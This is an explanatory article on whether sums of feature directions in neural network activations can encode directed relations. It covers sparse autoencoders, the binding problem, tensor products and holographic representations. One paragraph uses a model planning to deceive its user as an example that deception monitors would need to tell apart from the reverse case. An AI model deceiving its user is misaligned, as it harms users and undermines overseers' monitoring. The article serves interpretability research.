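# Can feature-based decompositions of neural network activations represent asymmetric relations?

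## What are feature-based decompositions and asymmetric relations?

A neural network computes with long lists of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A feature-based decomposition rewrites such a list as a sum of simpler lists, each representing how much of one concept, such as "dog", "past tense" or "French text", is present. These decompositions are often used in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network is computing. An asymmetric relation can hold in only one direction. For example, a wheel is part of a car, but the car is not part of the wheel. The question of whether these decompositions can represent asymmetric relations arises because reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the result, while much of what people say and know depends on order.

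### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then changes the vector at every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model has four hundred activations, so anyone describing "the" representation of a sentence has to specify which one they mean.

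Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus the output of every component so far (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The components are attention, which brings in information from other positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information already at a position. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, and *Sightline* (2026) builds its theory on this fact. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.

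In models that generate text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. In "the dog bit the man", the activation at "dog" therefore doesn't depend on the words that follow, including whether the dog bites or is bitten. The activation at "man" is the first that could represent the whole event.

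### Features and superposition

The assumption behind most decompositions is the linear representation hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, each $v_i$ is a direction of length one that stands for a feature, and $a_i$ is the amount of that feature present. For any given input most of the $a_i$ are zero, which is what "sparse" means in this literature. If the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, an inner product recovers each amount approximately: $a_i \approx \langle x, v_i \rangle$.

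The word "feature" does double duty. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use it for a property of the text, such as being a question or being about dogs, which exists whether or not any model represents it. Interpretability researchers more often mean the direction $v_i$ that supposedly stands for the property. Garg and colleagues also split the hypothesis in two. Linear representation is the equation above. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature has a readout vector $b_i$ whose inner product with $x$ lands within a small error of $a_i$. Multiplying out gives

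$$\langle b_i, x \rangle = \sum_j a_j \langle b_i, v_j \rangle$$

so every feature other than $i$ contributes some interference, unless its direction is perpendicular to $b_i$. The vector that reads a feature best need not be the one along which the network stores it.

Neither claim restricts what can count as a feature. "Dog" could be one, and so could "dog as the one doing the biting". But once the list of features is fixed, under the first claim the activation depends only on their values. Two sentences with the same values must then get the same activation, so the choice of features determines which sentences can have different activations.

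The list of features is presumably long. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a few thousand looks like too few for everything a language model has to represent. Superposition is the proposal that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a small example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is 1, the first feature is on; if $h$ is −1, the second is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0, just as it is when both are off, and this happens less often when the features are rarer.

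Overlaps are much smaller in a wide layer than in this toy example, but the collision still matters for relations, since any statement of a relation between two concepts has both of them active at once. Garg and colleagues prove bounds on the width this requires. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active together, a width of order $k^2 \log m$is enough to read all of them linearly, and a width close to $k^2$ is necessary. (With nonlinear readouts, $k \log(m/k)$ is enough.) The required width therefore grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the total number of features. A network that needed two features for every concept, one for the doer of an action and one for its target, would need little extra width for the doubling.

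### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

In a trained network nobody knows the $v_i$ in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that estimates them from a large collection of activations. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, with $x$ for the activation, its encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma(Ux + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix $U$, adds a bias $b$ and applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. Common choices for $\sigma$ are the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a function that keeps only the largest few entries. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of $D$, plus an offset $c$. Training reduces the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of nonzero entries small.

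The entries of $z$ are latents, and the columns of $D$ are the dictionary. Shi and colleagues avoid calling latents features because researchers are still trying to establish whether a latent matches anything the model uses. The size of the dictionary is not evidence of a match, since the researcher chooses it. One SAE for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live, but neither figure is a count of the model's features.

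For each activation, an SAE returns the active latents and their strengths. People usually attach a verbal label to each latent and read off the labels. This gives them a bag of features, a record of which concepts are present, with no order or grouping.

A linear probe starts from a property that the researcher names beforehand. The researcher collects activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fits a linear classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does well on new texts, the property is readable from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that even randomly initialised networks make broad families of properties linearly readable, so causal claims need an intervention. A poor score also doesn't show that the property is missing. In the one-number example, the best linear readout captures half the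 variance of each feature however rare the features become, while a readout that sets negative values to zero captures nearly all of it.

### Which relations have a direction

A relation is symmetric if, whenever it holds between $a$ and $b$, it also holds between $b$ and $a$, as with "is married to". It is asymmetric if it can never hold in both directions, as with "is larger than". "Directed" is a broader term for any relation in which swapping the two terms can change whether the statement is true. "Bites" is directed but not asymmetric, because a dog and a man can bite each other.

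"Causes" is usually considered asymmetric between particular events, so if one event caused another, the second did not also cause the first. But general conditions can cause each other, as when poor sleep causes anxiety and anxiety causes poor sleep. Logicians often count a thing as part of itself, in which case "is part of" is not strictly asymmetric. "Is a proper part of" excludes that case, so it is asymmetric.

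Most experiments on language models use sentences with an agent, who does something, and a patient, to whom it happens. These relations are directed but seldom strictly asymmetric. The experiments can show that a network distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", but not that it treats either one as excluding the other. Knowing that a wheel is part of a car, by contrast, includes knowing that the car is not part of the wheel. Strictly asymmetric examples have a different drawback. Given only "wheel", "car" and "part of", anyone can guess the direction from general knowledge, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the activation encoded it.

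Agent and patient are roles, or places in a relation, and whatever occupies a role is its filler. The two biting sentences have the same roles and fillers and differ only in binding, which is how fillers are matched to roles. A network might achieve binding with a separate feature for each combination of filler and role ("dog as agent", "dog as patient"), or by multiplying filler vectors by role vectors, as tensor product schemes do.

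It also matters where the relation comes from. If the prompt contains "the dog bit the man", the network has to construct the binding as it processes the text. By contrast, it learned in training that a wheel is part of a car, and can store that fact in its weights. Wattenberg and Viégas describe one form this stored knowledge might take, in which each relation has a fixed matrix $A$ and offset $b$ such that $t_i \approx A t_j + b$ whenever the relation holds between the things that the vectors $t_i$ and $t_j$ represent.

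Relations can also hold between entries of the dictionary itself. A latent for "dog" is related to a latent for "animal", and "dog as agent" is related to "dog as patient" because both concern the same animal. The SAE equations have no term for these relations. $D$ is a list of columns, and a researcher has to find out separately which ones belong together. So an SAE could succeed with a stated relation, by giving two reversed sentences different active latents, even though nothing in its dictionary shows that those latents are related.

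### The systematicity argument and the binding problem

Doubts about unstructured features long predate language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used them to argue against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Their premise is that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They call this systematicity, and contrast it with memorising a phrase book, where a person can learn one entry without learning the next. They suggest that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. A connectionist network, as they describe it, has only nodes that excite or inhibit one another. A node labelled "A&B" may cause a node labelled "A" to fire, but does not contain it. Nothing in such an architecture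 explains why a mind that can represent one of the two thoughts can also represent the other, so they conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought. They allow that a network could serve as the hardware for a system of structured symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider role-specific features and reject them. The set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object} specifies who loves whom, but if a second event is added, such as Bill hating Sally, the set no longer determines whether Mary is loved or hated. Finer features such as "agent of a loving of Mary" could fix that, but the number of primitive features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. These features still would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from the same sentence with cause and effect exchanged. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that "John-agent" and "John-patient",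 as primitives, are no more closely related to each other than either is to "has-a-handle", which leaves systematicity unexplained. This last objection is weaker than the others against modern networks. Unlike the problem with two events, it depends on features being bare labels, whereas directions in a vector space can stand in regular geometric relations to one another.

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) stress in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the 1988 argument is about representations, not behaviour. A model that answers correctly about both John and the girl has passed a behavioural test, but it may have used a shortcut. One has to examine its activations to find out.

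The binding problem reflects the same concern but predates Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trace a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961, and then through neuroscience, where the question was how a brain links each object's colour to its shape when several objects are in view. Their example is a red apple beside a green pear. A code with separate features for colours and shapes represents this scene as red, green, apple and pear, which is also how it would represent a green apple beside a red pear. The traditional name for this ambiguity is the "superposition catastrophe", where "superposition" means that patterns have been added together, not that features outnumber dimensions.

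Greff and colleagues define the problem more broadly, as a network's inability to combine information flexibly as the context demands, and argue that this is why neural networks fail to generalise as people do. Vegner and colleagues cite a counterargument by Ellie Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that large language models can already encode and process symbols. The failures that Greff and colleagues cite come from image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models of 2020 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about how a current model handles a dog and a man.

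## Can a sum of concept features tell "A causes B" from "B causes A"?

If each concept contributes the same vector whatever its role, it cannot. Write $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_{\text{causes}}$ for the three directions. Then

$$x(A \text{ causes } B) = v_A + v_{\text{causes}} + v_B = v_B + v_{\text{causes}} + v_A = x(B \text{ causes } A)$$

because the order of addition makes no difference. The two statements have the same activation, and the activation is all that a decoder has to work with. A function returns one output for one input, so a deep network trained on millions of examples would do no better here than a linear probe. Weighting the features doesn't help either, as long as each weight depends only on the concept it belongs to. (A network that gave the agent a larger weight than the patient would escape the argument, since it would no longer treat a concept the same way in both roles.)

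Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate the problem with a duck and a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives a reasonable description of a scene that contains both animals, but the sum is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara is perched on the duck.

The proof limits what a role-blind sum can represent, but a network's activations need not be such sums. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a "bag-of-numbers" cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They also trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence item by item and compress it into one vector, to write sequences out in reverse. The networks did this perfectly, so their vectors for 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 must differ and cannot be bags of numbers. Likewise, if any decoder can use a single activation to tell whether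 a sentence said "A causes B" or "B causes A", that activation contains more than a role-blind sum.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put a number on what such a sum leaves out. They work with images, and separate a feature code $F$, which lists the properties present in a scene, from an object code $O$, which lists the combinations of properties that make up its objects. Knowing $O$ fixes $F$, but not the other way round. For a representation $Z$, the binding information beyond the features is

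$$I(O; Z \mid F) = H(O \mid F) - H(O \mid Z, F)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. It can never exceed $H(O \mid F)$, the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. Carried over to sentences, $F$ is the set {dog, bites, man} and $O$ is the event. If both directions are equally likely, $H(O \mid F)$ is one bit. A role-blind sum is a function of $F$ alone, so it supplies none of that bit.

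All of this concerns a single vector, but a network can have information that its summary vector lacks. Huang and colleagues trained probes on image models and found that the one vector summarising a whole image contained less than half of the binding information, while the full set of vectors for the parts of the image contained almost all of it. Their objects are bundles of properties such as colour and shape, so the figures don't carry over to agents and patients.

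### Adding roles to the sum

An obvious repair is to add a feature for "agent" and another for "patient". It fails, because both biting sentences have an agent and a patient:

$$v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{bites}} + v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{agent}} + v_{\text{patient}}$$

is the sum for each of them. The markers do help when there is only one participant. "The dog bit" would have the agent feature and "the dog got bitten" the patient feature. With two participants, the markers show that somebody did something to somebody, which the verb had already made clear.

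*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the difference matters. A model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model, namely model, user, plan and deceive. Someone monitoring a language model for deception would want to know which was happening. Extra features for "deceiver" and "deceived" would not distinguish the two cases, because both features would be active in each.

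Role-specific features do better. "The dog bit the man" becomes "dog as agent" plus "bites" plus "man as patient", and the reversed sentence activates "man as agent" and "dog as patient" instead. The two sums differ whenever

$$v_{\text{dog-agent}} - v_{\text{dog-patient}} \neq v_{\text{man-agent}} - v_{\text{man-patient}}$$

Suppose a network built "dog as agent" by adding an agent vector to the dog vector, and did the same for every other concept and role. The two differences above would then be equal, and the sum would again not show which concept had which role. So a role-specific feature needs a component that depends on the concept and the role jointly. One way to get such a component is to multiply each concept vector by a matrix for its role, as the next section explains.

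### Two events at once

Even role-specific features that satisfy the condition fail when a sentence describes two events. Take "the dog bites the man, and the man chases the cat". Its features are

{dog as agent, bites, man as patient, man as agent, chases, cat as patient}

"The dog chases the man, and the man bites the cat" has the same six features. From these features, we can tell that the dog did something and that something happened to the cat, but not who bit whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this objection using an example about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. With $n$ events whose agents, verbs and patients are all different, there are $(n!)^2$ ways to assemble the features into events using each feature once, which gives four readings for two events and 36 for three.

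One could tie the roles to the verb, with features such as "dog as biter" and "man as bitten". The two sentences above would then have different features. But "the dog bites the man, and the cat bites the mouse" would still have the same features as "the dog bites the mouse, and the cat bites the man". To distinguish these, a feature has to stand for a whole event, so that "dog bites man" is a single direction.

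The table shows how many features each step requires, assuming 1,000 concepts, two roles and 50 relations. These counts exclude the 50 features for the relations themselves.

| Features in the sum | How many | Statements they fail to separate |
|---|---|---|
| One per concept | 1,000 | dog bites man / man bites dog |
| Concepts plus "agent" and "patient" | 1,002 | dog bites man / man bites dog |
| One per concept and role | 2,000 | dog bites man, man chases cat / dog chases man, man bites cat |
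| One per concept, role and relation | 100,000 | dog bites man, cat bites mouse / dog bites mouse, cat bites man |
| One per ordered pair and relation | 49,950,000 | event P because of event Q / event Q because of event P |

The last count comes from $1{,}000 \times 999 = 999{,}000$ ordered pairs for each relation, excluding pairs of a thing with itself. These features still don't determine which of two events caused the other, as Fodor and Pylyshyn noted. A separate feature for every ordered pair of events would, but there are about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ such pairs. For comparison, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe.

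The large number of event features is less of a problem for storage than one might expect. Under Garg and colleagues' bound, the width a network needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, and that logarithm is only about 2.3 times larger for 49.95 million features than for 2,000. Using features for whole events also reduces the number active at once, since one feature replaces three. A network would never need most of the 49.95 million, because few texts describe events such as a wheel biting a lawyer.

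Learning the features is harder. Each one needs its own examples, and a pair of concepts can be rare even when both concepts are common. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be frequent enough for an algorithm to find, while "inspiring architecture" is not. The sparse autoencoder that a researcher trains afterwards also needs enough examples of each feature, and even the 34 million latents of the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder are fewer than this small example would need. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains why larger dictionaries tend to include more combinations. A small dictionary might have latents for circle, square, red, blue and green, and use two of them for a red circle. A larger one has room for a "red circle" latent, which training for sparsity favours because it replaces two active latents with one. Some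 latents for whole events might appear in this way, but they would be for frequent events, from which a reader learns the least about direction.

### What role-specific features lose

Role-specific features work for a single event, but even then they split what the network represents about a concept across separate entries. A dictionary doesn't record which entries belong together, so anyone looking for everything the network represents about dogs has to find "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" separately. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such "echo" features could enlarge a catalogue of seemingly independent concepts. Zhang and McCoy similarly object that treating each combination of position and content as an atomic concept hides how the concepts are related.

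The missing link also matters for reasoning. "The dog bit the man, and the man chased the cat" implies that someone the dog bit chased the cat. Drawing this conclusion requires matching "man as patient" with "man as agent". It also requires knowing that the sentence is about one man, not two. Neither feature contains that information, because both stand for the concept "man", not a particular person.

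The geometry of the directions could supply part of what the list of columns lacks. If "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" share a component, their similarity is a clue that both involve the same concept. But each direction can't be just a concept component plus a role component, because swapping the agent and patient would then leave the sum unchanged. The directions must overlap enough to identify the concept, while also including a part that depends on the specific combination of concept and role.

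### Units that respond to several combinations

The counts above assume that every combination gets its own feature. O'Reilly and Busby (2001) reject that assumption in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*. They propose coarse-coded conjunctive units, where each unit responds to several combinations of properties and each input activates many units.

O'Reilly and Busby's smallest example has three colours and three shapes, with one ordinary unit for each. A scene contains two objects that differ in both colour and shape. The six units give a red circle beside a green square the same code as a red square beside a green circle. They add a seventh unit that is active whenever the scene contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. This separates all 18 possible scenes, because each set of two colours and two shapes fits two scenes, and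 the seventh unit is active for exactly one of them.

The trick extends to directed relations. For a single event with two different participants, the bag of concepts is missing only one bit. One extra feature can supply it, for example by being active when the agent comes before the patient in the alphabet. This feature is active for "dog bites man" and inactive for "man bites dog", and it likewise distinguishes the two orders for all 499,500 pairs that 1,000 concepts can form. So 1,001 features can suffice where ordered pairs needed 999,000. But the extra feature means very little by itself. To find out whether the dog is the agent, a decoder has to combine it with the identity of the other participant, and no weighted sum of the features can do that. Much of the feature count in the table therefore comes from requiring each feature to have a meaning of its own, which is what makes a decomposition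 readable.

O'Reilly and Busby then tested whether a network could learn coarse-coded units and generalise with them. The network received two objects on a four-by-four grid as input and answered questions such as what was at a given location, or where one object stood relative to the other. It had 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible inputs. It answered roughly 95 per cent of questions about familiar objects in new places correctly after training on about a quarter of these inputs, and roughly 80 per cent after training on about a tenth. Many hidden units came to respond to combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to location alone or object features alone.

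This is a good answer to the claim that conjunctive codes must be enormous or unable to generalise, but a weaker answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network's errors on two objects left out of training levelled off at about 15 per cent despite more training, even though those objects were new combinations of familiar features. Every input also had just two objects and one relation, so the task didn't include the two-event problem. O'Reilly and Busby doubted that such units are enough for the brain, and thought that it also needs selective attention, which would let it process one object at a time.

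### When general knowledge hides the loss

A representation can lose order completely and still seem to keep it when the concepts themselves suggest the order. The set {wheel, car, part of} suggests only one reading, so Huang and colleagues' $H(O \mid F)$ is close to zero. Even "the dog bit the man" is a poor test. If dogs did the biting in 95 per cent of such sentences, the unordered concepts would leave about 0.29 bits of uncertainty instead of one, and always guessing "dog" would nearly always be right.

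In ordinary text, the meanings of the words usually show who did what to whom. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, removed grammatical endings, shuffled the nouns and asked people which noun was the agent. English speakers were right about 89 per cent of the time and Russian speakers about 87 per cent. A classifier that did a similar task in 30 languages had a median accuracy of 87 per cent. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that word order and other grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10 to 15 per cent of sentences with a subject, verb and object. The sentences that need these cues include many descriptions of what people do to each other, such as "Ray helped Lu". On a random sample of text, a method that ignored word order could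 therefore identify the agent almost nine times out of ten.

Test designers can introduce the same problem by accident. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined benchmarks in which a model has to match a picture to its caption and reject an altered caption. Many of the altered captions were absurd or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse." Two text-only models, one that scores plausibility and one that scores grammar, beat 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, on nine of ten tasks. Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement with fluent, sensible altered captions and balanced it so that plausibility and grammar no longer gave away the answer. But only 246 of its 7,512 examples swap two objects, so a model's overall score reveals little about whether it can represent direction.

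A fair test needs pairs of concepts whose relation is plausible in both directions, such as poor sleep and anxiety, which can each cause the other. A method that gets both directions right for such pairs can't be relying on general knowledge. Zhang and McCoy's sentences about occupations also meet this requirement, since an actor can see a chef as easily as a chef can see an actor.

### Bags and sums

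*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether the active latents of a sparse autoencoder combine like items in a bag, so that "yellow shovel" keeps the latents for "shovel" and adds some for "yellow". Large enough autoencoders behaved this way in artificial data built from known features, but not in a language model. When up to five adjectives were put in front of each noun, the set of latents active at the noun changed far more than the noun's meaning did for people. So a latent may depend on context even when its label is a plain noun. But a difference between two sets of latents is not by itself evidence that they represent direction, because adjectives change the set without changing who does what to whom.

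A sum of concept features can't distinguish "A causes B" from "B causes A", however good the decoder, unless the features also encode roles, such as "A as cause". Role-specific features can make this distinction for one event at a time, and for several events if they are specific enough. Both kinds of sum are weighted sums of directions in activation space, and someone reading the output may have trouble telling which kind they have. For example, if an autoencoder has separate latents for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" but the researcher has labelled both "dog", the labels lose the distinction between the two roles even though the latents preserve it.

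## How can an ordered pair be written into a vector?

Adding concept vectors loses their order, but a network could preserve it by first multiplying each vector by something that depends on the concept's role. "Dog" then contributes one vector as the agent and another as the patient, so two sentences that differ only in swapping agent and patient usually get different sums. Proposals for doing this differ in what they multiply by, how many dimensions the result has and how accurately the concepts can be recovered from it.

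To compare the schemes, let dog be (1, 0) and man be (0, 1). For schemes that need role vectors, let agent be (1, 0) and patient be (0, 1). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both biting sentences. The plain sum is (1, 1) for both sentences.

### A matrix for each role

Choose one matrix $A$ for agents and another, $B$, for patients. An event with agent $x$ and patient $y$ becomes

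$$r = Ax + By$$

Wattenberg and Viégas, who survey several decades of such proposals, call this additive matrix binding. In the example, let $A$ copy a concept's two numbers into the first and third places of a four-number vector, and let $B$ copy them into the second and fourth. "Dog bites man" is then (1,0,0,0) + (0,0,0,1) = (1,0,0,1), and "man bites dog" is (0,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,0) = (0,1,1,0).

We can tell whether the agent has feature $v_i$ from the inner product of $r$ with $Av_i$, and whether the patient has it from the inner product of $r$ with $Bv_i$. For $r$ = (1,0,0,1), the inner product is 1 with $A\,$dog and 0 with $B\,$dog, so the dog is the agent and not the patient.

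Some pairs of matrices don't work. Subtracting the vectors for the two orders gives

$$(Ax + By) - (Ay + Bx) = (A - B)(x - y)$$

so the order survives unless $A - B$ sends $x - y$ to zero. If $A$ and $B$ are equal, the scheme is just a plain sum with an extra step.

The example used four numbers where a single concept needs two. A transformer can't do this, because its activations have the same number of dimensions throughout. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore make $A$ and $B$ square. If the matrices are random and orthogonal, which means they preserve lengths and angles, and the features $v_i$ are nearly perpendicular, then all the vectors $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are nearly perpendicular too. But this only works in a space with many dimensions. In two dimensions, let $A$ leave vectors unchanged and let $B$ turn them a quarter turn anticlockwise. "Dog bites man" becomes (1,0) + (−1,0) = (0,0), while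 "man bites dog" becomes (0,1) + (0,1) = (0,2). The vectors differ, so they still encode the order, but every inner product for "dog bites man" is zero and the readout finds no agent or patient.

Attention does something similar to matrix binding. An attention head multiplies information from an earlier token by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the activation at the current token. At "man" in "the dog bit the man", this could produce $v_{\text{man}} + Av_{\text{dog}}$. With several earlier tokens, the formula becomes

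$$r = x + A_1y_1 + A_2y_2 + \dots + A_ky_k$$

where each matrix provides a slot that one layer can write to and a later layer can read. The slots don't need separate parts of the vector, since they can overlap in the way features do.

Wattenberg and Viégas list three ways in which attention departs from the formula. First, networks also apply nonlinear functions and normalisation. Second, a single head's matrix has low rank, so it carries some features and drops others. Third, different heads' matrices are not guaranteed to be nearly perpendicular to each other or far from the identity, the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. A head with a matrix close to the identity would do little more than plain addition.

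### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave vectors to the roles as well as to the fillers. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The tensor product $f \otimes r$ of a filler and a role is the grid of all products of a number from $f$ with a number from $r$, and a whole structure is the sum of its filler-role products:

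$$S = \sum_k f_k \otimes r_k$$

For "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the grids are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each concept and a column for each role. Written out row by row, they are (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0), exactly as with matrix binding. This is no accident. Multiplying a filler by a fixed role vector is a linear operation, so every role has its own matrix. In the other direction, any matrix binding is a tensor product with perpendicular role vectors, followed by one large matrix that places $A$ and $B$ side by side.

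*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form $W(\sum_k f_k \otimes r_k) + b$. The matrix $W$ can stretch and rotate the grid until no single number in the result is interpretable, but the vectors still have a systematic geometry.

Both schemes produce a sum of role-specific features. "Dog as agent" is (1,0,0,0), "dog as patient" is (0,1,0,0), "man as agent" is (0,0,1,0), and "man as patient" is (0,0,0,1). Subtracting the patient feature from the agent feature gives (1,−1,0,0) for the dog and (0,0,1,−1) for the man. Because these differences are unequal, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have different sums, (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0).

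Unlike a bare list of role-specific features, these schemes include a rule for generating them. A network that has a vector for "cat" and a matrix for agents can represent a cat as an agent even if cats never appeared as agents in its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that "John-agent" and "John-patient" would be unrelated primitives, but here they are related through the shared vector for John. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models have an independent feature for every combination of word and position, and a model with shared matrices or role vectors doesn't need them. But these schemes show only that a network can be systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted an explanation of why a mind has to be.

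### Getting the fillers back

Reading a filler out of a tensor product is called unbinding. If the role vectors are linearly independent, each role $r_i$ has a dual vector $u_i$ whose inner product is 1 with $r_i$ and 0 with every other role in the structure. Multiplying the grid by $u_i$ then returns the filler $f_i$ exactly. Perpendicular role vectors of length one are their own duals, so in the example, multiplying the grid by the agent vector returns the dog vector.

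Overlapping roles show why the duals matter. Change the patient vector to (0.6, 0.8), so that its inner product with the agent vector is 0.6. "Dog bites man" is now

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying it by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is the dog with some of the man mixed in. Smolensky calls this intrusion. The dual vector for the agent, (1, −0.75), gives exactly (1, 0). The price is sensitivity to noise, which increases with the length of the dual. That length is 1.25 here, and would be about 3.2 if the two roles overlapped by 0.95.

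Unbinding can also recover the dog's role if we multiply by the dog vector from the other side. If the dog bit itself, the result is the sum of the agent and patient vectors.

Neither scheme solves the previous section's problem of two events if it simply adds the events together. Smolensky points out that the pairs *ab* and *cd*, with roles for first and second position, have the same sum as *ad* and *cb*. Choosing better vectors can't fix this, because the two sums contain the same terms.

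One solution is to bind the fillers to each other. The dog's role then becomes "the one paired with the man", and the event is $\text{dog} \otimes \text{man}$, or (0,1,0,0) in the example. "Man bites dog" is (0,0,1,0). For two biting events,

$$\text{dog} \otimes \text{man} + \text{cat} \otimes \text{mouse} - \text{dog} \otimes \text{mouse} - \text{cat} \otimes \text{man} = (\text{dog} - \text{cat}) \otimes (\text{man} - \text{mouse})$$

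which is zero only if the dog and cat have the same vector or the man and mouse do. If the verbs differ as well, each event needs a product of three vectors. These products demand more of a network than matrix binding does. A layer can apply a fixed matrix directly, but here it has to multiply two quantities that both change from sentence to sentence.

### Length and interference

The products also get long. If a concept vector has 4,096 numbers, binding it to one of two roles, each a vector of two numbers, gives a product of 8,192 numbers. Binding two concepts to each other gives about 16.8 million, and binding two concepts and a verb would give almost 69 billion. A network with activations of 4,096 numbers has to compress these products or use a binding scheme that keeps the original length.

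Either way, vectors that should be perpendicular will overlap slightly. Smolensky calculates that two random directions in $N$ dimensions have an expected overlap, ignoring its sign, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(N-1)}}$$

This is about 0.08 in 100 dimensions and 0.0125 in 4,096. If a structure uses random $N$-dimensional role vectors and reads out each filler with its own role vector, the expected intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 bindings for $N = 100$ and about 81 for $N = 4{,}096$. Smolensky describes this estimate as very conservative, since it adds the sizes of errors that would partly cancel. If all 80 unwanted fillers in the 4,096-dimensional case shared a feature, random signs would typically leave a net error of about 0.14 in that feature, not 1.

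The same arithmetic applies to matrix binding within a fixed length. Suppose the dog and the man each have 20 active features in a 4,096-number activation. With random directions, the 39 other features add a typical error of $\sqrt{39/4096} \approx 0.10$ to the readout of any one feature. For the dog alone the error would be 0.07, so adding the man increases it by roughly 40 per cent. It is still easy to tell a feature with strength 1 from one that is absent.

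### Holographic reduced representations

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, compresses the product of two vectors to the length of one of them. The method, circular convolution, lays out all the products in a grid and adds them along diagonals that wrap around at the edges:

$$t_j = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} c_k x_{j-k}$$

with the subscripts counted modulo $n$. To recover $x$, reverse the order of every number in $c$ except the first and convolve the result with $t$. This gives a noisy copy of $x$, provided that the vectors are long and their entries are random, independent and centred on zero. A separate memory then compares the copy with every known item and returns the closest.

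Circular convolution is commutative, so convolving two fillers directly loses their order. Convolving dog with man gives (0,1), and so does convolving man with dog. Binding each filler to its role preserves the order. Agent with dog gives (1,0) and patient with man gives (1,0), which add up to (2,0), while the reversed sentence gives (0,2). The compression still loses information. "Dog bites dog" and "man bites man" both become (1,1), whereas the tensor product keeps them distinct as (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1). With long random vectors, the loss appears as noise instead of exact collisions.

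Another remedy is to rearrange the numbers in one filler before convolving. Shifting every number along by the same amount doesn't work, because the result is still the same in both orders. A two-number vector can't be rearranged any other way, so the example needs a third number. With a zero added, dog is (1,0,0) and man is (0,1,0). Swapping the last two numbers of whichever filler comes second then makes "dog bites man" (0,0,1) and "man bites dog" (0,1,0).

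| Scheme | Dog bites man | Man bites dog | Length, if a concept has $n$ numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1,1) | (1,1) | $n$ |
| Concept times role | (1,0,0,1) | (0,1,1,0) | $2n$ |
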